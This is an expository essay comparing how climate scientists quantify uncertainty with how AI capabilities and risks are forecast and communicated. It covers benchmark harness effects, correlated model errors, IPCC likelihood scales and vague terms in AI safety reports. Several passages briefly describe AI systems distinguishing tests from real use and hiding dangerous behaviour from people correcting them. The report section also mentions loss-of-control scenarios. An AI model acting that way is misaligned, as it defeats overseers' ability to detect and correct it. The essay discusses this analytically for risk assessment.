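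Anyone who drew a line through the spring scores would have forecast almost no progress. Scores that close to zero give very little information about how near a system is to succeeding. Van Adrichem and colleagues address this problem with hints.

All those scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects an AI system to the games. A second harness uses features the developer built for its own system, such as keeping the system's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarising long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses, with several settings for how much the system reasons before it acts.

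| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness changes the score by 36 points at the maximum setting and by about 80 at the low setting. Sol and Astra differ by 55 points on the standard harness, so the uncertainty from the harness is of the same order as the difference between models. In an emergent constraint calculation, a measurement error as large as the spread between models leaves the projection no narrower. Averaging repeated runs won't remove the harness uncertainty, because it isn't random.

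OpenAI had noticed the effect earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that such features matter.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare systems from different companies under the same conditions. For a risk assessment, a harness with the developer's features may be closer to how people will actually use the system. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. A forecaster who fitted a trend to those two scores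 would have mistaken a change in software for growth in ability.

### How many separate observations?

AI systems share training text, designs and sometimes direct ancestry, so 77 systems aren't 77 independent observations. This reduces the advantage of a relation across 77 systems over one across 16 climate models. Zhang and colleagues had results from about 7,000 systems, but many were versions of the same few base systems with different later training.

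Researchers have measured the dependence between AI systems by checking whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among systems that come from the same company, share a basic design or are similar in size. Errors were also more correlated among more accurate systems, even when their designs and developers differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when forecasting on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 systems on rough numerical estimates and finds an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after reducing the influence of extreme cases. In that study, systems from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

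Some of this correlation may come from the questions, since a wrong answer key would make every system appear to err in the same direction. Still, by the formula used earlier for climate models, 15 systems with a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones.

The consequences for a fitted relation are less direct, because they depend on whether systems depart from the line together. Suppose the 77 systems of Ruan and colleagues are spread evenly over their 21 families, and departures within a family have a correlation of 0.8. If the families are independent, the 77 systems provide as much information as about 25 independent systems. If departures in different families also have a correlation of 0.3, because developers train on much the same internet text, the number falls to about three. These correlations are invented, and the calculation applies to the overall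 height of the line. The slope would be affected less if weak and strong systems shared the same error equally, but the finding that accurate systems are more alike suggests that they may not.

A first correction would be to count families of systems instead of individual systems. A better test is to leave out every system from one company, fit the relation to the others, and predict the ones left out. This test would still miss the effect of a new training method that all companies adopt in the same year, just as a comparison between climate modelling centres misses the effect of a cloud formula that all their models share.

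### Why AI forecasters could still do better

AI researchers have advantages over climate scientists. They can build systems that differ in only one respect, and they can check a prediction about a slightly larger system by building it. Delphi, the family of systems in the longest forecast by van Adrichem and colleagues, covers 12 levels of computing power, with three separately trained copies at every level except the highest. A climate centre can vary the parameters of its own model in a similar way, but it can't build another Earth to check the model's predictions.

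New test cases also arrive quickly. Cox and colleagues published their constraint on climate sensitivity in 2018 and could test it about two years later, but only on a new generation of climate models, not the climate itself. Ruan and colleagues could test their predictions within four months on the systems they had set out to predict. Williams and colleagues covered four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

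A developer could use this speed to build a record of how accurate its forecasts are. Before each release, it would publish a forecast rate for each kind of misbehaviour, along with a baseline forecast of no change. Afterwards, it would publish the actual rates. After ten releases with 20 categories each, outsiders would have 200 comparisons between forecast and actual rates. These would not be independent, but they would show how often forecasts miss by a factor of two or ten, which kinds of misbehaviour are hardest to predict, and whether the method beats the baseline.

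The record would mostly cover frequent, fairly mild failures, since catastrophes are too rare to score. It would also come from releases in which people used each new system much as they had used the last. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a system can access or do. A developer that gives its agents control of a company's network for the first time would be making such a change.

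## How do expert assessments put a likelihood on conflicting evidence?

A record of past forecasts helps only with events that recur, and an emergent constraint narrows the range of estimates for one quantity at a time. Governments also ask broader questions, such as how far the planet will warm or whether people could lose control of AI systems, and the evidence on these often conflicts. They usually ask a panel of experts, who must weigh the evidence and describe their uncertainty in words that readers will understand as intended.

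### Confidence and likelihood

Climate science has detailed rules for putting a likelihood on conflicting evidence, but it took decades to agree on them. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), its working group on physical science had mostly stated likelihoods, while the group on impacts had combined likelihood with confidence. After a meeting in July 2010, the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out common rules with two separate scales.

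Confidence is a judgement about how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use these two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula links the ratings to the levels, but confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement. Confidence is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance.

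Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a fixed band.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely. According to the note, numbers are preferable to a word when authors have enough information to give them.

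How much authors know determines which scale they may use. If they understand a process poorly or can't measure it, they report only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If they know whether something will rise or fall but not by how much, they may add a level of confidence. If they can give a range, they can attach a likelihood. For a single event, they should state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

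Authors also rate causes and effects separately, because a single rating for both would hide which one is in doubt. For example, they might have high confidence that an ice sheet's collapse would raise sea level by several metres, but low confidence about whether it will collapse this century.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, so authors must publish an account of how they got from the evidence to the rating, so that others can check each step.

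### From three kinds of evidence to one range

For most of the period since 1979, expert assessments had put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) narrowed that range in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* by combining three kinds of evidence.

The first line of evidence was an understanding of individual processes. The team estimated each feedback, such as the response of low tropical clouds, from satellite data, theory and detailed simulations, then added the feedbacks together. The second was the warming observed since the nineteenth century, and the third was ancient climates, including that of the last ice age.

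Each kind of evidence has a different weakness. The historical record does little to rule out high climate sensitivity, because pollution may have hidden some of the warming. Evidence from ancient climates does more, since a very sensitive planet should have cooled more in the ice age than the evidence suggests, but researchers have to infer past temperatures from shells, sediments and ice.

To combine the different kinds of evidence, the team estimated how probable each kind would be if a given sensitivity were the true one, and repeated this for every possible sensitivity. Multiplying the probabilities for a given sensitivity gives its combined support. The invented example below has only three possible sensitivities, which start out equally probable.

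| Climate sensitivity | Process evidence | Historical record | Ancient climates | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 19% |
| 3 degrees | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 76% |
| 5 degrees | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.048 | 5% |

All three columns count against 5 degrees, though none excludes it. For sensitivity to be 5 degrees, all three kinds of evidence would have to be wrong in the same direction, which is improbable if their errors are independent. If the historical record merely repeated an error in the process evidence, it would add no information, and the probability of 5 degrees would be 9% instead of 5%.

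Sherwood and colleagues obtained a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 degrees. They then repeated the calculation with different starting assumptions and different treatments of the evidence, and the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 degrees. The wider range allows for some structural uncertainty, but only from the alternatives the team considered.

The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science drew on this work and also considered emergent constraints. It gave a best estimate of 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 and a very likely range of 2 to 5. It assigned high confidence to most of these limits but only medium confidence to the upper limit of 5 degrees, because higher values could not be ruled out. The likelihood describes how probable the range is, and the confidence level marks the limit that new evidence is most likely to move.

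The likely range was half as wide as before. Its lower limit rose by one degree and its upper limit fell by half a degree.

### Models that run too hot

The 2021 assessment also changed how the IPCC uses climate models. In the previous report, the IPCC took the range that covered 90% of the models' temperature projections and called it only "likely" (a probability of at least 66%), to allow for errors that the spread between models doesn't show. For a bell-shaped distribution, treating a 90% range as a 66% range makes the uncertainty about 1.7 times as large as the models' spread.

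Widening the range of model projections helps if the range is centred in roughly the right place. But many CMIP6 models had climate sensitivities well above the range the IPCC considered likely, so a wider range would still have been centred too warm. For global temperature, the IPCC therefore stopped weighting every model equally and adjusted the projections to fit past warming and the new estimate of climate sensitivity.

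Other researchers often kept using the plain average. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem* that this could exaggerate the effects of climate change, and suggested two remedies. Researchers can leave out models whose transient climate response falls outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 degrees, or they can compare all the models at the same amount of warming, regardless of when each model reaches it. A model that reaches 2 degrees a decade too early may still simulate rainfall well at that level of warming.

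The second remedy keeps more of the ensemble but doesn't provide dates. The first does, but it removes models that may represent some process better than the others do. Since the upper limit of 5 degrees was assigned only medium confidence, there is a good case for keeping a few hot models to describe an improbable but severe outcome.

### How readers understand the words

A precise scale is of little use if readers interpret its terms differently. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the intended probabilities. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers' estimates closer to the official meanings.

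The error matters most for near-certain findings and for rare disasters. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 75% believes the finding has a 25% chance of being wrong, when the intended chance is at most 10%. Similarly, a danger rated "very unlikely" is meant to have a probability below 10%, so a reader who takes the phrase to mean 25% will overestimate it.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also write that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the outcome is, and that readers react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. They recommend giving both figures.

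Confidence ratings are also hard to infer from a sentence's wording. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) took 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, removed the confidence labels and asked three language models to restore them. The best, GPT-4, was right at most 47% of the time, and three people without expertise averaged 36%. All three models assigned too much confidence to findings labelled low or medium. The models are now old and three people are a very small sample, but the result suggests that sentences often sound equally firm whatever their rating. A journalist or an AI system that drops the label when summarising a report may therefore make a tentative finding look settled.

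### Whether consensus hides the extremes

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that climate scientists tend to understate alarming outcomes. In their view, scientists value restraint and worry about looking alarmist, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a mild one. Consensus can add to this tendency, since the statement everyone accepts is often the most cautious one.

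Sea level is the usual example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out future rapid changes in ice sheet flow, which models could not yet calculate. The report said so, but many readers would have remembered only the numbers.

The rules for confidence may have a similar effect. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to report findings of low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern. Lacombe and colleagues found almost no "very low confidence" statements in the sixth assessment. The advice keeps weak claims out of the reports, but it relies on authors to recognise which ones are important enough to include.

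The omissions can matter a great deal. Suppose a central outcome has a 95% probability and would cost $1 billion, while an extreme one has a 5% probability and would cost $100 billion. The expected cost is $5.95 billion, and an assessment that described only the central outcome would leave out $5 billion of it, or 84%.

Defenders of the IPCC can point out that its rules address the problem. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and to quantify them if possible. In 2021, the IPCC wrote, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. With the hot models, too, the less dramatic answer had better support. So a cautious statement isn't necessarily biased, and the charge has to be examined for each quantity. It is most convincing where a panel has left something out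 of its numbers because nobody could calculate it.

### How two international reports on AI express uncertainty

AI now has two international assessments that resemble the IPCC's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. The General Assembly had appointed the panel's 40 experts.

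The executive summary and introduction of the first report use words such as "likely" without defining them. "Likely" is applied both to a forecast with no date (AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks") and to an estimate of a present quantity (adoption rates in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%"). On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Without such a definition, a reader can't tell whether the writers meant 55% or 95%.

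"Plausible" is even vaguer. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 it is plausible that progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This is a useful warning not to assume a single future, but it covers nearly every possibility, and no outcome could prove it wrong. The full report adds numerical forecasts and four scenarios, which are more informative.

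Some findings have no qualifier. The summary describes scenarios in which nobody can regain control of an AI system and states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Under the IPCC's rules, authors may leave out a qualifier only if the evidence is overwhelming. Yet the next sentences warn that AI systems increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The finding may have been correct, but a confidence rating would have shown how much it depended on tests that the writers themselves considered less reliable than before. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also says that experts differ widely on how likely such a loss of control is.

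The United Nations panel's report doesn't define a scale of likelihood or confidence. The panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity and the effectiveness of regulation. The list shows where evidence is weak, much as the IPCC's ratings do, but it doesn't distinguish a subject with few studies from one with many studies that conflict.

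On biological weapons, the panel finds that AI is steadily lowering the expertise a person needs, but that the size of the risk is poorly understood. The IPCC's rules allow a panel that knows the direction of a change but not its size to state its confidence in the direction. With such a statement, governments would have known how firmly to rely on the finding that AI is lowering the expertise needed.

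A scale could also help describe the evidence about jobs. The panel cites one study in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, and another that found almost no effect in Denmark. An IPCC author might split this evidence into two findings. The finding that AI has reduced employment overall would have little support so far, while the finding that AI has reduced the hiring of young workers in some occupations might be rated "medium evidence, low agreement". Even without probabilities, both findings are more informative than saying that the effects are unclear.

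The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect every member to endorse every point, so readers can't tell which findings nearly everyone supported and which divided the panel. The IPCC, by contrast, rates agreement separately for each finding.

The two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Yoshua Bengio chaired the earlier report and co-chairs the UN panel, at least two other people contributed to both, and the UN report repeatedly cites the earlier one. Shared authors and sources create the same problem as shared code in climate models.

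The UN panel had only about three months between its first meeting and publication, which may explain why it did not agree on a scale. It could agree on one for its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

### What developers mean by "low" and "cannot rule out"

AI developers publish their own judgements of risk, and these judgements can affect whether they release a system. Anthropic has used both "very low" and "low" to describe the risk from misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, which covered Claude Opus 4.

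Terms such as "very low" and "low" rank risks but don't give their size. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean a rise from 0.1% to 1%, or from 1% to 2%, and a regulator might respond very differently to each. "Risk" can also mean either the probability of harm or that probability combined with the harm's severity. If a system gains access to more important computers, the expected harm may rise even though the probability of misbehaviour stays the same. Readers who know the IPCC's terms could also be misled, because the IPCC uses "very low" to describe confidence in a finding, and very low confidence in a finding of danger would not imply that the danger is small.

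The phrase "cannot rule out" has a different purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level of hacking capability. By early September, it had classified Astra at that level. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new systems because tests could not rule out that the systems would help novices develop biological weapons.

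The phrase "cannot rule out" makes sense as a trigger for safeguards, because a company should act before it has proof if a missed danger would be much worse than an unnecessary precaution. But the phrase describes probability poorly. If a company rules out a danger only when it puts the probability below 1%, "cannot rule out" covers everything from 1% to 100%, a far wider range than any term on the IPCC's scale covers. Two systems with probabilities of 2% and 80% would receive the same description.

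Statements about guarantees have the same weakness. When the UN panel's report came out, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. People who think a catastrophe is probable can agree with this, and so can people who put the chance at one in ten thousand.

A developer could keep the precautionary trigger and add a numerical estimate. For example, it might state that it adopts the strictest safeguards whenever its estimate exceeds 5%, and that its current estimate is 10 to 40%. Outsiders could then dispute the estimate and the trigger separately. The United Nations panel notes that developers currently define their own thresholds, with no standard evaluation or outside verification.

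### A proposal to borrow the IPCC's process

Better terms will not help unless a panel has a fair way to choose between them. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, adapt the IPCC's process. Bommasani distinguishes gathering evidence from forming a consensus about what it means. The International AI Safety Report already gathers evidence well, but no established body was forming a consensus when the proposal appeared, which was before the UN panel existed.

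Governments and organisations nominate experts to write IPCC reports, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise while balancing regions and disciplines. The authors settle disagreements through repeated discussion rather than votes, and can describe alternative interpretations when they fail to agree. Outside reviewers comment on several drafts. Governments then go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

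Bommasani suggests starting with inexpensive trials. NeurIPS could set up a permanent working group, invite papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and survey its members before and after a public debate. Two technical questions would come first: which tests of AI systems are reliable enough for use in law, and how to decide which systems a law should cover. Governments have often decided coverage by the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to risk.

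To the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, Bommasani replies that climate scientists also once disagreed strongly and reached a consensus only through sustained effort. People who disagree about the future can still agree on what to measure. For instance, researchers who disagree about how dangerous it is to publish powerful AI systems largely accept that the right question is how much danger publication adds to what already exists.

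This reply works better for the two technical questions than for the probability of a catastrophe. A panel can compare tests by running them, but it can't settle that way what AI systems will do in untested conditions. Bommasani acknowledges that a panel seeking consensus can play down extreme risks, and that AI experts disagree most about these risks.

Bommasani also describes the IPCC as using terms tied to likelihood scales when its authors can't reach a consensus. Under the stricter guidance from Mastrandrea and colleagues, authors who find low agreement and limited evidence should report both and give no likelihood. An AI panel that overlooked this rule could present an unresolved disagreement as a seemingly precise probability.

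Another problem is that NeurIPS depends heavily on money and attendance from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, as they do when the conference reviews papers. But a decision about which systems a law covers could be worth far more to a company than the acceptance of a paper, so the pressure would probably be greater.

### The spread and record of expert forecasts

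Surveys record each expert's view separately, so the experts don't need to reach a consensus. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel of experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050. Superforecasters, who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, answered 2047.

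These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. A median date of 2050 therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. The figure is approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't give the exact median of the combined forecast. Quoting "2050" without the condition overstates the panel's confidence that AGI will arrive by then.

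In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project expected much faster progress. They put the arrival of an "automated coder", which could take over the programming work at a leading AI company, at around 2028 to 2030. Part of the 20-year gap arises because the forecasts concern different milestones, and automating programming is much easier than surpassing professionals in every desk job. The rest reflects disagreement about whether automated programmers would greatly speed up AI research and bring AGI soon afterwards, or whether slow experiments and scarce computing power would hold research back.

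Nobody can check the forecasts for 2050 yet, but the dates for some shorter-term forecasts have passed. The institute's panel had forecast a score of 14% on one coding benchmark, and AI systems reached 33%. The UN panel gives a similar example from mathematics, where several AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

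Both errors were in the same direction, and the institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It doesn't follow that AGI will arrive much sooner than 2050. AI systems have often done much better on tests than in ordinary work, so experts could underestimate test performance and still be right about performance in ordinary work. Analysts also can't tell from a few errors whether a panel is well calibrated. They would need many forecasts with stated ranges to count how often a 90% range contained the result.

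Even so, the panel's error on the benchmark is useful because readers can compare 14% with 33% and adjust their trust in the next forecast. They could not have done this if the panel had called rapid progress "plausible".

### When experts disagree about structure

A probability is harder to interpret when experts disagree about how the world works and not only about the numbers. Economic forecasts for AI are an example. The UN panel cites estimates that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI takes over all work. In a large survey the panel also describes, economists' median forecast for US productivity growth in 2030 was about 1.2% a year, or 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly.

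The vast majority of the disagreement among the surveyed experts remained when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, and was about how labour markets would absorb AI. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore resolve only a small part of it. To resolve the rest, researchers would need to learn more about how firms and workers respond to AI.

Averaging can hide such a division. Suppose half of a panel believes that developers will be able to correct dangerous behaviour as it appears, and puts the risk of a disaster at 2%. The other half believes that AI systems will learn to conceal such behaviour, and puts the risk at 60%. The average is 31%, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, although nobody on the panel believes that figure. If 60% of the members held the second view, the average would be 37% and the term would change to "about as likely as not", without any new evidence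 about AI.

The panel could instead report that a disaster is very unlikely if correction keeps working, and about as likely as not if AI systems defeat correction by hiding dangerous behaviour from the people correcting it. It would then rate the evidence for each view. This follows the IPCC's practice of assessing causes and effects separately, and it directs researchers to the panel's disagreement over whether AI systems can hide such behaviour.

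Decision-makers may still want one number, and sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect their choice. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and a safeguard that prevents it costs $1 billion, the safeguard is worth buying whether the risk is 2% or 60%. If the safeguard costs $10 billion, it is worth buying at 60% but not at 2%. The average of 31% favours buying it, but that average gives the two views equal weight, which they may not deserve. When the choice depends on the estimate like this, the panel should publish both, so that the government can see which assumption its decision depends on.

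## How have climate projections fared outside the conditions they were built on?

Whether AI risk assessors should copy these methods depends partly on how well the methods have worked. Nobody can check the IPCC's likelihoods for 2100 yet, but researchers can compare some older projections with what happened, and can test climate models against a volcanic eruption and evidence of ancient climates. The models have done well on global average temperature and much worse on many regional changes. They have almost no track record on abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ocean current.

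### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed each one's publication, up to 2017 at the latest. They analysed the projection in the IPCC's 2007 report separately, because the ten years of data since then were too few to judge it.

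The first test compared the projected rate of warming with the measured one. A projection passed if uncertainty could explain the difference between the two, at the 95% level. Ten of the 17 passed. Of the other seven, four had projected too much warming and three too little.

To separate errors in a model's physics from wrong guesses about emissions, Hausfather and colleagues ran a second test, in which they divided the warming by the change in forcing and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

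implied transient response = 3.7 W/m² × warming / change in forcing

They did this for each projection and for the real planet. Nobody knows the actual forcing exactly, so they used 1,000 estimates of it. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this test.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues, which featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario they considered most plausible gave about 54% more warming than the planet experienced. Much of the excess came from the scenario's forcing, which rose 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because they overestimated future methane and halocarbons (industrial gases such as those once used in refrigerators). For each unit of forcing, the model gave about 21% too much warming (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), an error within the uncertainty.

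An error in a model's physics affects every later projection from that model, whereas modellers can correct a wrong emissions path and run the model again. But a government that had planned for the 1988 scenario would have prepared for more warming than occurred, whichever error was responsible.

The rise from 10 passes to 14 also exaggerates the improvement. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average score was 0.69 on both tests. The second test is often less precise because the actual forcing is uncertain, which makes it easier to pass.

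Some early models were also right partly by luck. Several from the 1970s ignored the ocean's delaying effect and assumed that the air reaches its final temperature at once, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The errors largely cancelled, and one 1970 projection scored 0.91 on the first test but only 0.41 on the second.

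Modellers in the early 1970s could not have tuned their models to a warming trend, because many scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades. Their successful projections are therefore better evidence than a later model's match with the same years. However, the planet warmed by less than one degree over the period, so the test can't show how accurate models would be at three or four degrees of warming.

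### A forecast before the result

In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw 20 to 30 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed droplets that reflected sunlight. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) used the model behind the 1988 projection to forecast strong cooling that would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992, with record warmth returning later in the decade. Before the outcome was known, Hansen called the eruption "an acid test" in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*.

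The forecast needed an estimate of the forcing as well as a model. The group used measurements presented that September to estimate that Pinatubo's forcing would be about 1.7 times that of the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. The model was crude even then. It divided the atmosphere into only nine layers, and its ocean currents could not respond to the eruption.

*Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a report in *Science*, judged the forecast of about half a degree of cooling correct after the 1992 temperatures were available. *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996), a fuller comparison, found that surface cooling peaked at about 0.5 degrees in the autumn of 1992. But the model cooled somewhat more than the planet overall, and the northern winters of 1992 and 1993 were both about 0.4 degrees warmer than simulated.

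The model was also partly wrong about the stratosphere, where the droplets absorb heat and warm the air around them. The simulated warming faded too soon because the group had assumed that the droplets would shrink within months, as measurements had suggested after El Chichón, but Pinatubo's grew for about a year. Here too, an incorrect input caused an error that could look like a fault in the model's physics.

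Pinatubo was a fair test of how a model responds to a brief forcing, but it provides little evidence about climate sensitivity because the eruption's forcing ends before feedbacks have much effect. Suppose an eruption produces a forcing of −3 W/m² for 18 months, and warming the surface by one degree takes as much heat as 8 W/m² supplies in a year. Under the simple energy equation, the planet cools by 0.50 degrees if the feedback strength is 1.3 W/m² per degree (a climate sensitivity of 3.0 degrees) and by 0.52 degrees if it is 0.8 (a sensitivity of 4.9 degrees). Sato and colleagues estimate that natural fluctuations make the average cooling after large eruptions uncertain by 0.05 to 0.1 degrees, which would hide a difference of 0.02.

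### Climates of the distant past

Testing climate sensitivity requires a larger and longer-lasting change, and the Earth has been through several. In the Paleoclimate Modelling Intercomparison Project (PMIP), modelling centres simulate the same ancient periods with agreed inputs, such as the Earth's orbit, greenhouse gases and ice sheets. Researchers then compare the results with evidence such as pollen, shells and ice. *The PMIP4 contribution to CMIP6* (Kageyama, Braconnot and colleagues, 2018) describes the five periods in the project's fourth phase.

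| Period | Date | Main difference from 1850 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last millennium | 850 to 1849 | Volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun | Natural variability over decades and longer |
| Mid-Holocene | 6,000 years ago | An orbit that gave the north more summer sunlight | Monsoons and regional temperature |
| Last Glacial Maximum | 21,000 years ago | Huge ice sheets and less greenhouse gas | Response to a large forcing |
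| Last Interglacial | 127,000 years ago | Much more spring and summer sunlight in the Arctic | Sea ice and ice sheets in a warm Arctic |
| Mid-Pliocene Warm Period | 3.2 million years ago | Carbon dioxide at 400 parts per million | Long-term response to carbon dioxide |

Every participating centre must simulate at least one of two past climates, the mid-Holocene or the Last Glacial Maximum. The Last Glacial Maximum is especially relevant to projections because the forcing and warming since then are about as large as those projected between now and 2100.

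Kageyama and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no centre had developed or calibrated its projection model to reproduce past climates, so tests against those climates were more independent than a match with twentieth-century warming. The inputs to these tests are uncertain, though. For example, researchers have proposed several shapes for the ice sheets of the last ice age, and the shape affects the simulated winds and temperatures.

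In the previous phase of the Paleoclimate Modelling Intercomparison Project (PMIP), the models reproduced large-scale changes reasonably well, such as temperature changing more over land than over the ocean, and more near the poles than in the tropics. They did poorly on regional patterns. Six thousand years ago the African monsoon brought rain much further north than it does now, and models have failed to reproduce the full shift since the project's first phase in the 1990s. The models that best simulated the modern climate were not consistently the best at simulating past ones.

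CESM2, a climate model based at NCAR, reproduced twentieth-century warming well and matched many present-day observations better than its predecessor did, but its climate sensitivity was 5.3 degrees. Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner used it to simulate the Early Eocene, a very warm period about 50 million years ago that is not one of PMIP4's five. According to *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* (2020), published by UCAR, which manages NCAR, the model produced tropical land temperatures above 55°C. That is too hot for photosynthesis, yet fossils show that rainforests grew in the tropics at the time. The simulated global average was at least 6 degrees warmer than geological evidence suggests. CESM2's predecessor, with a sensitivity of 4.2 degrees, came much closer.

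CESM2's excess warmth in the Early Eocene could have come from an overestimate of carbon dioxide, which scientists have to infer from fossil plants and the chemistry of ancient sediments. Ice cores give a much better record of carbon dioxide for the last ice age. *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) reports that CESM2 cooled by more than 11 degrees in a simulation of that period, while one estimate from geological evidence puts the actual cooling at 4.4 to 6.8 degrees. CESM2 was therefore too hot in a warm period and too cold in an ice age, as an oversensitive model would be.

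Researchers later traced most of the excess ice-age cooling to the model's clouds. The code included an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles. When they removed this limit and calculated cloud processes in shorter time steps, the climate sensitivity fell to about 4 degrees and the ice-age cooling came close to the evidence. Both versions reproduced twentieth-century warming, so comparing them with that record could not have shown which was better. Comparing them with the ice-age evidence did, but it is no longer an independent test of the revised version, because the researchers used it to choose the changes.

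CMIP7's Assessment Fast Track now includes an ancient climate. *A sea ice free Arctic* (Sime, 2026) describes the experiment, which is based on the Arctic of 127,000 years ago. The region then received about 70 W/m² more sunlight in spring and summer than it does today, and it sometimes lost all its summer sea ice. The Arctic could be ice-free in summer again within 10 to 20 years, so the experiment tests models under conditions they may soon be used to project.

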